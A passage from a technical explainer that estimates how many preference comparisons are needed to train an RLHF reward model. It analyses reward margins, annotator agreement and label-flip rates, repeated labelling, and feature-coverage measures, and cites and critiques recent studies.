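These are upper bounds, so actual regret may fall faster. A short argument gives the tighter exponent in the last column. If the reward model picks a response that is worse than the best by some gap, its errors on the two scores must add up to at least that gap. Mistakes with a gap above t therefore contribute at most 2E/t to regret. Mistakes with a gap of t or less can happen only on prompts where another response is within t of the best, so they contribute at most a constant times t × t^(α/(1−α)), or t^(1/(1−α)). Choosing t to balance the two contributions gives a bound on regret proportional to E^(1/(2−α)). Much of the apparent benefit of clear preferences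 in the third column therefore arises because that column's bound is loose at low α.

The smoothness of the reward can matter far more than α. The √(1/N) rate is the limit for very smooth rewards. For a reward with ten inputs and only about one bounded derivative, the proven rate is N^(−1/12), so halving the bound takes 4,096 times the data even with α close to 1. With known features, E falls as 1/N if the comparisons cover them well. Under the tighter exponent, halving the bound then takes 4 times the data at α = 0 and 2 times as α approaches 1.

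Luo and colleagues also ran a simulation with 16,384 training comparisons, two possible responses and a known reward. They replaced the win probabilities of 10% to 80% of the pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. As the share of altered pairs rose, regret increased and varied more between runs. But this mainly tests the effect of bad labels, because the true rewards never changed. Many altered pairs still had a clearly better response, but their labels were close to coin flips, and about half of the new probabilities favored the worse response.

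Luo and colleagues point out that one can check the margin condition from estimated win probabilities, whereas assumptions about the reward itself are often impossible to verify. The check would require many votes, because α depends on how many prompts are close to a tie, and distinguishing a 55% win probability from 50% takes about 380 votes on a single pair.

### Keeping only the pairs with wide margins

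If pairs with narrow margins have unreliable labels, discarding them might help. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried this on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a first reward model on about 120,000 pairs, used it to estimate each pair's margin, and trained new reward models on the 40% to 90% of pairs with the widest margins. They then optimised policies against these models and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' responses with the dataset's preferred responses on 512 test prompts.

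| Base model | Win rate, all pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-margin subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% (70% of pairs) | 69.9% (40% of pairs) |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% (40% of pairs) | 89.8% (60% of pairs) |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% (60% of pairs) | 75.0% (50% of pairs) |

The wide-margin subsets beat the random ones by 6 to 9 points. Lin and colleagues picked the best subset size after seeing the win rates, but they did this for both kinds of subset, so the comparison is reasonably fair. With Llama-2, a random 40% of the pairs worked as well as all of them, so the full dataset was probably larger than this policy needed.

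Accuracy on held-out pairs was about the same whichever pairs Lin and colleagues kept, but the reward model's average confidence in the annotators' choices, which the paper calls calibrated accuracy, increased. Higher confidence without higher accuracy isn't obviously an improvement, but it may explain the better policies, because wider reward margins have more influence on the policy relative to a fixed penalty for straying from the original model.

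The filter didn't save any labelling, since Lin and colleagues needed labels on every pair to train the model that estimated the margins. A planner could instead score unlabelled pairs with an existing reward model and send annotators only the pairs with wide margins. But those are the pairs on which the existing model's predictions are most confident, so the annotators would mostly confirm its predictions.

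### Widening margins by choosing the best of N

Best-of-N selection, described earlier, changes the margins during collection. In their paper on this kind of data, Pukdee and colleagues analyse a simple version in which an annotator always finds the true best of N responses and the rejected response is a fresh random one. Let F be the share of the generating model's responses that are no better than a given response, so that F = 0.9 at the 90th percentile. With unlimited data, Bradley-Terry training recovers a score equal to the logarithm of how over-represented a response is among the winners. If there are many possible responses, this makes the margin between A and B approximately

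(N − 1) × log(F(A)/F(B)).

The margin between a 90th-percentile response and a median one is therefore 0.59 at N = 2 and 8.8 at N = 16. For two random responses to the same prompt, the average margin is N − 1. Unusually, a planner can calculate these margins before collecting any labels, because they depend only on percentiles and N. However, they reflect the collection method, not how strongly people prefer one response to another. Two responses that barely differ in quality can have a wide margin if many of the model's responses fall between them.

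Selection also widens some margins much more than others. At N = 16, the margin between the 10th percentile and the median is 24, but the margin between the 90th and 99th percentiles is only 1.4. RLHF soon produces policies that mostly write good responses, so the margins that matter most for a policy are those between good responses, which are among the narrowest.

In simulations of this design, larger values of N gave higher accuracy when comparisons were scarce. With 8,192 or more comparisons, N = 2 was at least as accurate as any larger value. With 131,072, it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8, although its average margin was only about a seventh as wide. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to feature coverage, since a large N produces few comparisons between middling responses. With real prompts from UltraFeedback, they found that small N matched the accuracy of large N as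 data grew but didn't exceed it. They suggest that coverage may have mattered less there because the test pairs weren't spread evenly over all possible responses.

Changing which responses the model generates could also widen the margins, because under the formula the margin between A and B grows as more responses fall between them in quality. For a safety dataset, Pukdee and colleagues found that adding low-scoring responses to the pool improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones made it substantially worse. For school mathematics problems, adding high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy, probably because fewer responses then fell between plausible wrong answers and correct ones.

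### Estimating margins before the main order

Outside best-of-N selection with an ideal annotator, a planner has to estimate margins some other way. The cheapest option is to score the candidate pairs with an existing reward model, which needs no new labels. But different scorers disagree about which pairs have small margins. *Less is More* (2025) compared margins from a separate reward model with margins from implicit rewards, which measure how much more likely a language model becomes to write a response after training on preferences. The two kinds of margin were only weakly correlated, and some pairs with large positive margins on one measure had strongly negative margins on the other. Implicit margins from Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters agreed closely, but similar models trained in the same way can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that the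 margins are right.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, also found that the two measures often contradict each other. They selected pairs by the gap between the margin a reward model assigns and the implicit margin the language model already has. Training on these pairs gave better results than training on pairs chosen by existing measures. A wide margin is apparently most useful when the language model hasn't learned it yet, so the value of a pair depends on the starting model as well as on the annotators.

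Even if an existing model ranks the margins correctly, their scale may be wrong. Suppose it assigns a margin of 2 to pairs whose true margin is 1. The forecast number of votes needed to settle the order of one pair then falls from 14 to 3, while the number needed to estimate the margin to within a fixed error nearly doubles. A planner can correct a uniform scale error with fairly few labels. About 100 labels on pairs with a true margin near 1 would determine the scale to within roughly 23%, but they wouldn't correct a model that is wrong about which pairs are close.

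Errors in the scale of reward margins can be very large. In their paper on what preference learning recovers, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and reported margins between 8.8 and 11.3. Taken literally, a margin of 8.8 means that annotators choose the worse response about once in 6,600 comparisons, far less often than people actually do. The margins were also a poor guide to accuracy on a shared test set. The model trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset had the narrowest margins, at 8.8, and reached 78.4% accuracy, while the model trained on Anthropic's dataset had margins of 10.8 and reached only 74.0%. The UltraFeedback model had the widest margins and the highest accuracy, but the test pairs also came from UltraFeedback. Pukdee and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to evaluate margins in practice.

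Annotators can also report how strong their preferences are, though only once a pilot is under way. One annotator's "clear" preference may be another's "slight" one, and neither word corresponds to a particular margin. *ResponseRank* tested such reports on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. It compared strength only between labels from the same annotator, which removes differences in how people use the words. Adding stated strength to training raised the benchmark score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using the agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. The 30% reduction in pairs mentioned earlier came from this agreement signal, so it required several labels per pair. The experiment measured how useful these signals are for training and did not use them to forecast a sample size.

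Response times are easy to record, and people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists often describe this with a diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for one option builds up until it reaches a threshold. The evidence builds up at an average rate proportional to the difference in value, so a wide margin leads to a quick and predictable choice. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) show that the variance of the estimated weights grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but only polynomially when response times are added. If all pairs have the same margin, their formulas imply that a timed label is worth 1.2 ordinary labels at a margin of 1, 3.3 at a margin of 3, and 15 at a margin of 5. Timing therefore helps most in measuring margins wide enough to make the order obvious,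 and adds little for near-ties.

These gains assume that the diffusion model is correct and that the planner can separate decision time from the rest of the response time. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on image preferences, where the time needed to take in the options is often treated as constant. They note that in language tasks it may depend on the text. In simulations with artificial response times, *ResponseRank* matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, however, real response times were a poor signal even after they were grouped by annotator and text length, probably because the annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, which added to the recorded times. Simpler forms would remove that added time but not the reading time. Two 300-word responses take more than two minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and differences in reading speed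 can easily hide a few seconds of hesitation.

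## Does annotator agreement show how much data is needed?

Annotator agreement is much easier to measure than reward margins, and it seems like a natural guide to sample size because labels that other annotators dispute are presumably less reliable. To estimate the number of comparisons needed, a planner has to convert agreement into a flip rate and then work out how many extra comparisons that flip rate requires.

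### From agreement to a flip rate

Suppose annotators choose independently, and each prefers response A to response B with probability p. Two annotators agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2p − 1)². If a is the agreement averaged over all pairs, then

2a − 1 = average of (2p − 1)².

Shen and colleagues cite 73% agreement among the annotators for InstructGPT, which makes the left-hand side 0.46. If every pair has the same flip rate ρ, then 2p − 1 is ±(1 − 2ρ), so 1 − 2ρ is √0.46, or 0.68, and the flip rate is 16%. Even a perfect reward model would then match only 84% of single labels.

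Flip rates vary across real pairs, and the ceiling depends on how they vary. Suppose annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. Agreement is again 73%, but a perfect reward model matches only 73% of labels. This case and the case of a uniform flip rate are the two extremes, so agreement of 73% implies a ceiling between 73% and 84%.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) assumes the lower extreme. Three experts labelled each of its 5,651 pairs of research reports, with 71.4% agreement, and the paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound on any model's accuracy. The ceiling on accuracy against single labels could be as high as 83%. The paper's own model reached 65.7%, so it may have much more room to improve than the paper suggests. The third label doesn't help locate the ceiling, because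 with two options, how often all three experts agree follows directly from how often any two do. Four labels per pair would begin to separate the two extremes.

Many papers report agreement as κ, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If both options are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and κ equals 2a − 1, the quantity in the identity. For the research reports, both are 0.428. κ can be misleadingly low when one label is rare. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators agreed on 75.8% of judgements about whether a response left out relevant information (κ = 0.120) and 78.4% of judgements about whether it leaked private information (κ = 0.558). The first κ is so low because annotators marked only 16.5% of responses as leaving something out. Preference labels avoid this problem if the order of the two responses is random.

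### What a flipped label costs

Suppose two candidate reward models contradict 20% and 25% of perfectly clean labels. If a random 16% of labels are flipped, a model that contradicts a share R of clean labels contradicts

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R

of the noisy ones. The two shares become 29.6% and 33%. The better model still looks better, which is why, as Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains, a learner can still pick the best candidate by counting errors. But the gap has shrunk from 5 points to 3.4, while the sampling error is about the same. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so seeing the smaller gap equally clearly takes (5/3.4)² times as many labels, or about 2.2. In general, the factor is

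1 / (1 − 2ρ)².

With a single flip rate ρ, this is 1/(2a − 1). Equivalently, n noisy comparisons have the same effective sample size as n(1 − 2ρ)² clean ones.

*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) gets the same factor by correcting the loss for label flips. With a known flip rate of ρ = 16%, the loss is 1.24 instead of 1 for contradicting a label, and −0.24 instead of 0 for matching it. Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the clean loss. But its two values are 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as far apart, and the number of labels needed grows with the square of the distance between them.

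The table applies the formulas to recent agreement figures and to the InstructGPT figure. The helpfulness and summary figures come from the small study by Banerjee and colleagues described earlier.

| Task | Agreement | Flip rate, if uniform | Range for the ceiling | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 60% | 28% | 60–72% | 5.0 |
| Research reports | 71.4% | 17% | 71–83% | 2.3 |
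| InstructGPT | 73% | 16% | 73–84% | 2.2 |
| Privacy (*PrivacyAlign*) | 78.1% | 13% | 78–87% | 1.8 |
| Helpfulness | 80% | 11% | 80–89% | 1.7 |

When agreement is low, a small change in it changes the factor a lot. The summary figure comes from 50 pairs, so its standard error is 7 percentage points. The factor would be 3 if the figure were one standard error higher and 16 if it were one standard error lower.

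Agreement figures also depend on how researchers treat ties. In MultiPref, the dataset that *ResponseRank* used, 26% of annotations are ties. If 26% of pairs are true ties and annotators agree on 80% of the rest, forcing a choice on every pair would lower agreement to 72%.

### The same agreement can lead to opposite forecasts

Near-ties also cause disagreement, without anyone making a mistake. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and every margin is 1.65, they agree on 73% of pairs. Since p(1 − p) equals (1 − (2p − 1)²)/4, the identity gives

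average of p(1 − p) = (1 − a)/2.

This is the information per comparison in the large-sample formula from the section on statistical theory. For 2,048 features and a typical error of 0.5 in each learned margin (a squared error of 0.25), the forecast is 61,000 comparisons at 73% agreement but only 41,000 at 60%, because closer choices give more information about the size of a margin. If we assume random flips instead, the same drop in agreement raises the requirement from 2.2 to 5 times that of clean labels.

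The conflict disappears if the planner mainly cares about order. Keeping the typical error to half the margin takes about 22,000 comparisons at 73% agreement and 44,000 at 60%, because margins are narrower at 60%. Either way, a planner who puts 0.135 into the large-sample formula and then multiplies the result by 2.2 counts the same disagreement twice.

If some labels are flipped at random on top of Bradley-Terry choices, the number of labels needed does increase by an extra factor of at least 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the share flipped. With 16% of labels flipped, the factor for measuring a margin is 2.2 for near-ties, 2.5 at a margin of 1, and 7.5 at a margin of 3. It is largest for wide margins because their size has to be estimated from the rare choices of the worse response, which are hard to distinguish from random flips.

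### An experiment with flipped labels

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of noise by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of training comparisons. The table shows what share of its peak accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
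| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

The paper's text describes performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped. The table doesn't support this, since every combination lost between 5% and 21% of its peak accuracy. Measuring the loss against the peak also understates it, because random guessing already gets half the pairs right. For example, a model that kept 78.9% of a 70% peak accuracy would be at 55%, having lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

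Flipping 30% of labels should cut the effective sample size by a factor of 1/0.4², or 6.25, equivalent to halving the dataset 2.6 times. Noise already in the labels doesn't change this factor, because independently flipping 30% of them multiplies 1 − 2ρ by 0.4, whatever the original flip rate ρ.

For SafeRLHF, Shen and colleagues report an average gain of 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points per doubling of the data, depending on the model. Losing 2.6 doublings should therefore lower accuracy by 6 to 12 points. If peak accuracy is 75%, the models should keep 83% to 92% of it. They kept 85% to 94%, which is good agreement for such a rough calculation.

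The prediction is less accurate on Anthropic's dataset. Since 10% to 25% of that data was enough for 95% of the full accuracy, a 6.25-fold cut, which leaves 16% of the data, should reduce accuracy by around 5%. The actual losses were 7% to 21%. Flipped labels may have reduced accuracy more than the formula predicts because some margins were wide, or because the models partly memorised wrong labels. The largest loss could also be due to a bad training run, since the table gives only one figure for each combination, with no error range.

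The experiment mostly shows that accuracy changes slowly with the amount of data. Flipping 30% of the labels seems fairly harmless for the same reason that discarding 84% of a clean dataset would. But recovering the lost accuracy would take at least six times as many comparisons.

Flips also distort margins, and more data doesn't fix that. With 30% flips, annotators appear to choose the better response at most 70% of the time, so ordinary training would never learn a margin above log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, even with unlimited data. A true margin of 1 would be learned as 0.37. Shen and colleagues saw the reward models' predicted probabilities cluster around 50% as they added noise. The responses can still be ranked correctly, which helps to explain why noise reduces accuracy less than confidence. Noise that falls mostly on near-ties may also do little harm to policies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias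 (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found the same form of growth with data when about a third of the labels differed from the noiseless ones.

### Does disagreement make the requirement quadratic?

Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis on the limits of AI systems, *The Deterministic Horizon*, gives a much more pessimistic forecast. It states that ranking n items takes on the order of n log n comparisons if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, but n²/γ² if the model is even slightly wrong. γ is the largest gap between a true choice probability and the one predicted by the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. Guo converts annotator agreement of κ ≈ 0.65 into γ ≈ 0.08 and concludes that an example project needs about 15,000 comparisons instead of 800.

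Annotator agreement doesn't determine γ. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a margin of 2.2 on every pair they label, κ is about 0.65 and γ is zero. If everyone instead prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, agreement is perfect (κ = 1), but no set of scores can reproduce the cycle. The model must give at least one of these three preferences a probability of 50% or lower when the true probability is 100%, so γ is 0.5.

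Guo gives no formula for the conversion and attributes the values to two earlier studies of annotator disagreement, one of which is about how people in different cultures judge offensiveness. Estimating γ would require win probabilities for many pairs that share responses, to check whether the margins are additive. Detecting a gap of 0.08 at two standard errors takes about 150 votes on a single pair, but most preference datasets have only one vote per pair.

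The bound also has problems. In n²/γ², doubling γ cuts the requirement to a quarter, so a worse fit would require less data. The proof in the appendix gives log n/(4γ²) comparisons and then equates this with n²/γ², although for 500 items log n is about 6 and n² is 250,000. The inequalities in the main text's shorter proof imply a bound proportional to n²γ²/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in reward between two items. That bound shrinks to zero as γ does, so it doesn't show a sudden jump.

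Guo's simulations suggest that misspecification can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. With 100 items, the number rose from 1,847 at γ = 0 to 15,329 at γ = 0.01. But the simulations rank a fixed list in which every item has its own score. A reward model's training data rarely include the same response in many comparisons, and the model learns from features that responses share, so the number of items is the wrong measure of its task.

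### Carelessness, near-ties and lasting differences

More data helps with some kinds of disagreement but not others. If annotators sometimes misclick or skim, and do so equally often on all pairs, their errors average out with the amount of extra data already calculated. If two responses are nearly equal, more comparisons can reveal which is better, although choosing the wrong one hardly matters. But if some people consistently want short answers and others want long ones, more comparisons only give a more precise estimate of the split.

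A single label can't show which of these applies. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) considers an ideal detector that knows the true margin m and must decide whether a label was flipped, when both possibilities are equally likely beforehand. Its error rate is 1/(1 + e^|m|), or 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Identifying every flipped label in a dataset of n comparisons takes margins of about log n. For the 16,000 comparisons in WebGPT, that is 9.7, far wider than most real margins are likely to be.

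Asking the same person to judge a pair twice removes differences between people as a source of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to each of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten of them returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response on 68% of the pairs, with 74% agreement where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Near-ties would produce this pattern, but the sample is too small to be sure of the difference. Some changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. Still, people's own inconsistency clearly accounts for a good deal of disagreement.

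*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical annotator in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, routinely gave similar prompts scores at least 15 points apart. Dropping the worst annotators therefore wouldn't remove most of these inconsistencies, though some may reflect real differences between the prompts.

Other disagreements reflect differences in what people want. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed examples from each of two datasets and found disputes over length, format, personal taste, and whether or how a model should refuse. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. This requires data that include who gave each label, or at least some information about them.

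A pilot could measure how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. Let s be the share of pairs on which the same person makes the same choice twice. Then 2s − 1 is the average of (2p − 1)² with each person's own p, whereas 2a − 1 uses the average p across people. The difference, 2(s − a), is the variance between people in 2p − 1. If people agree with themselves on 85% of pairs and with each other on 73%, then 2s − 1 is 0.70 and 2a − 1 is 0.46, so about a third of the consistent signal is personal. With 200 pairs and three labels each, two of them from the same person, the gap between s and a would have a standard error of roughly 4 percentage points. At $1.30 per label, this costs $780. The second labelling has to come late enough that people don't remember their first answer.

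Lasting differences between annotators are a problem for some targets but not others. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that with just two annotators who have different rewards, no algorithm can always recover their average reward, even from unlimited comparisons. Suppose 60% of labels favor A. Both annotators might choose A 60% of the time, giving an average reward margin of 0.41. Or one might choose A 99.9% of the time and the other 20.1%, giving an average margin of 2.8. The two cases look identical without knowing who gave each label. More data would confirm that most labels favor A, which is enough if the target is the majority's choice, but it wouldn't reveal the average margin.

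### One label per pair or several?

A planner with a fixed budget can label many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. With a 16% flip rate, the majority of three labels is right 93% of the time. The effective-sample formula equates 12,000 single labels with about 5,500 clean comparisons. Collecting three labels per pair with the same budget covers 4,000 pairs, and their majority votes are equivalent to about 3,000 clean comparisons. Training on all three labels separately avoids the loss from majority voting, but the reward model is still trained on only a third as many different pairs.

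Worst-case theory also gives repeated labelling no advantage. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares training directly on noisy labels with first cleaning every label by majority vote. The bounds for both methods contain the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)², and the one for majority voting is slightly worse by logarithmic terms. In image classification experiments with a fixed labelling budget, *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) found it best to label as many images as possible, once each. Its theory supports this only when annotators are good enough, and its method estimates each annotator's reliability, which ordinary reward model training doesn't do.

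Paying for better labels is different from paying for repeated ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on a mix of high-quality labels, priced at $1 each, and weak labels from a much smaller model, priced at 10 cents each. In one example, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above $1,024. Random errors alone are unlikely to explain the result at large budgets, because more weak labels would average them out. The small model probably makes the same mistakes repeatedly, and the larger model learns them.

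Liu and colleagues found something similar at a much larger scale. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to their initial dataset barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Even if 40% of the uncurated labels had been flipped at random, they would be equivalent to 480,000 clean comparisons under the effective-sample formula. That is more than the 290,000 curated pairs that were enough to train a reward model that beat the best previous open model. Random flips are therefore unlikely to be the main problem. The labels may have been consistently wrong, or the pairs may have added little useful information.

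Repeated labels are still useful when the disagreement itself is informative. For example, *ResponseRank* needed 30% fewer pairs by using agreement among four annotators. But four labels on each of 70% of the pairs is 2.8 times as many labels as one on every pair, so this saves money only if the labels already exist or new responses cost much more than annotators' time. A planner needs repeated labels on only a few hundred pairs to estimate agreement for a forecast.

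## Does coverage of the feature space show how much data is needed?

Unlike reward margins and annotator agreement, feature coverage doesn't depend on the labels. It can show in advance that a reward model will never learn what it needs to from a dataset, but using it to estimate how many comparisons are needed is much harder.

### Features that never vary

Suppose a response has two features, its length and whether it cites sources, and the true reward is a weighted sum of the two. In every training pair, the responses are equally long and only one cites sources, so the feature difference is always z = (0, 1). The covariance matrix Σ, the average of zzᵀ, then has a 1 for sources and zeros everywhere else. The weight a reward model puts on length therefore doesn't affect how well it fits the labels. Even a million more such pairs would improve only the estimate of the weight on sources.

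Suppose length also differs by one unit in 1% of the pairs, independently of sources. If the pairs are near-ties, estimating the weight on sources with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 comparisons, as before, but estimating the weight on length with the same precision takes about 40,000. The planner could avoid most of those 40,000 comparisons by adding 400 pairs that differ in length by one unit.

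Preference data usually have a deliberate gap of this kind, because both responses answer the same prompt and so features of the prompt alone never differ. The gap doesn't matter if the reward model only has to rank responses to the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would fill it, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for them because they increase the expected difference between the two items and so improve annotation quality.

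Features need to be checked together, not just one at a time. Suppose only the longer response cites sources in 99% of pairs, and only the shorter one does in the other 1%. Length and citation both differ in every pair, but the labels mostly determine the sum of their weights. Estimating either weight separately takes about 25 times as many comparisons as it would if the two features varied independently.

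### Eigenvalues and comparison graphs

To catch such gaps, the planner can check every direction in feature space, meaning every weighted combination of features. For a direction u of length 1, the average squared difference between paired responses along u is uᵀΣu. In the last example, it is 1.98 in the direction where length and sources rise together and 0.02 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The lowest value in any direction is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. If that eigenvalue halves, the planner needs twice as many comparisons to keep the same precision in the worst direction.

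A similar measure exists for items that each have their own score. The items form a graph with an edge between each pair that annotators compare, and Σ becomes the graph's Laplacian matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding a constant to all scores changes no comparison. The second-smallest, called the Fiedler value, is zero if the graph is in separate pieces. Shah and colleagues proved that the total squared error of the scores is at most proportional to d/n divided by the Fiedler value.

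The error in the worst-estimated direction can be a poor guide to the total error. If annotators compare each of 100 items only with its neighbours in a chain, relating the first item to the last means adding up 99 estimated differences and their errors. The chain's Fiedler value (its smallest nonzero eigenvalue) is about 2,000 times smaller than that of a design in which all pairs are compared equally often. But the large-sample error depends on the sum of the reciprocals of all the nonzero eigenvalues, and when items are nearly tied, that sum is only 34 times as large for the chain. If annotators instead compare every item with one central item, the sum is only twice that of the all-pairs design.

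Graph measures also depend on the assumed model of choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a connected graph and unlimited labels are enough to recover every score. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies weaker assumptions, including a model in which the better item always wins with the same probability, however large the gap. Under that model, comparing items only with one central item shows which are better than it and which are worse, but not the order within either group. The paper shows that, for many common designs, assigning the items to positions in the graph at random makes accurate estimation possible again.

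For a reward model, the comparison graph itself is nearly useless because most comparisons use two new responses, so the graph splits into disconnected pairs and its Fiedler value is zero.

### Covering the best responses

A planner who cares about regret doesn't need to cover every direction. The concentrability coefficient measures only how well the data cover the responses that the best policy would choose. The version that Zhu and colleagues use is

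Λ = √( (φ* − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ* − v) ),

where φ* is the average feature vector of the best responses and v is a reference vector. (If Σ can't be inverted, they use Σ + λI, as before.) Λ is the coverage factor in their √(d/n) bound on regret, and they prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The sample requirement therefore grows with Λ².

The reference vector v matters because comparisons only provide information about differences between responses. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature never varies, so the coefficient is unbounded with v = 0, even though one comparison covers the only difference between the responses. With v = (1, 0), the coefficient is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

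The larger problem is that φ* depends on which responses are best, which is what the labels are supposed to show. In the earlier dataset, where the longer response nearly always cites sources, Λ² is about 1 if the best responses are one unit longer than usual and one unit better sourced, but 100 if they are one unit shorter and one unit better sourced. The same unlabelled pairs are thus consistent with two forecasts that differ by a factor of 100. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the coefficient can't be computed exactly from data for this reason, and lists approximate substitutes such as ridge leverage scores, which measure how unusual a response's features are relative to the dataset.

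Another version of the coefficient doesn't use features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action and how often the data contain it. The sufficient number of samples grows in proportion to this ratio. For language models the ratio would be enormous, because a dataset almost never contains the exact 300-word answer that the best policy would write. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) points out that such ratios don't capture the quality of a dataset when rewards share structure across responses.

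### Comparing training pairs with test pairs

The smallest eigenvalue depends on the units of the features, so its size means little by itself. The connectivity degree of Pukdee and colleagues solves this by dividing by the variation in the test pairs. For a weighted sum of features it is

c = the smallest value of (uᵀΣ_P u) / (uᵀΣ_Q u) over all directions u,

where Σ_P is the covariance matrix of the training pairs and Σ_Q that of the test pairs. It equals 1 if the two kinds of pair have the same distribution. With one score per item and a uniform test distribution, a version of the measure that divides by the variance of single scores equals the number of items times the Fiedler value. The definition also works for neural networks, although the planner then has to search for the two reward functions that agree most on the training pairs relative to the test pairs. Such a search can miss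 the worst case, so it tends to overestimate connectivity.

The margin error on test pairs is at most the margin error on training pairs divided by c. This seems to give a simple forecast, in which the planner calculates the requirement for perfect coverage and divides it by c. But c describes only the worst direction. The large-sample formula gives an expected test error of

trace(Σ_Q Σ_P⁻¹) / (n p(1 − p)).

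The trace sums the ratio of test variation to training variation over all d directions, so it equals d when training and test pairs match. The table compares the two forecasts, assuming 2,048 features, near-ties and a margin error of 0.25.

| Variation in the training pairs, relative to the test pairs | Connectivity | Forecast from connectivity | Forecast from all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in every direction | 1 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
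| 1% as much in one direction | 0.01 | 3.3 million | 34,000 |
| 25% as much in half the directions | 0.25 | 131,000 | 82,000 |
| None in one direction | 0 | No finite number | No finite number |

In the second row, one poorly covered direction hardly affects the average error, but dividing by connectivity multiplies the forecast by 100. The trace is a better basis for forecasting average error and needs no more data than connectivity. Connectivity is more appropriate if the planner can't tolerate a large error in any direction, for instance because policy optimisation might exploit it.

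### How many directions carry real variation

If some directions barely vary in either the training or the test pairs, the planner may not need to learn their weights at all. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) replaces the number of features in one of its bounds with the effective dimension,

d_eff(t) = v₁/(v₁ + t) + … + v_d/(v_d + t),

where v₁ to v_d are the eigenvalues of the feature covariance and t is a threshold. A direction with much more variance than t counts as nearly 1, one with variance t counts as ½, and one with much less counts as nearly 0.

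The answer depends on the threshold t, so a forecast needs a way to choose it. If the true weights have a typical size of 1 in every direction and training shrinks the estimates by the right amount, the expected margin error is roughly d_eff(t)/(n p(1 − p)), with t = 1/(n p(1 − p)). This threshold falls as the number of comparisons grows, so more directions count toward d_eff.

The next table applies this to 2,048 features, with p(1 − p) = 0.2 and a margin error of 0.25. Every row has the same total variance, which gives a typical true margin of about 1.3.

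| Variance of the i-th direction | Effective dimension at the target | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same for all | 1,700 | 35,000 |
| Proportional to 1/i | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Proportional to 1/i² | 9 | 180 |

Every row has 2,048 features, but the requirement varies by a factor of almost 200. It is therefore worth measuring how quickly the variance falls off, which the planner can do without labels. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on a low-dimensional surface, so the last row may be closer to reality than the first.

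The last row is also the riskiest to use. It relies on the assumption that directions with little variance have ordinary weights, and so contribute little to the reward. But a proof's correctness might have only a small effect on the features and still matter a great deal to the annotator. A reward model trained on 180 comparisons could then have a low average error but fail to distinguish correct proofs from wrong ones.

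### Combining coverage with margins

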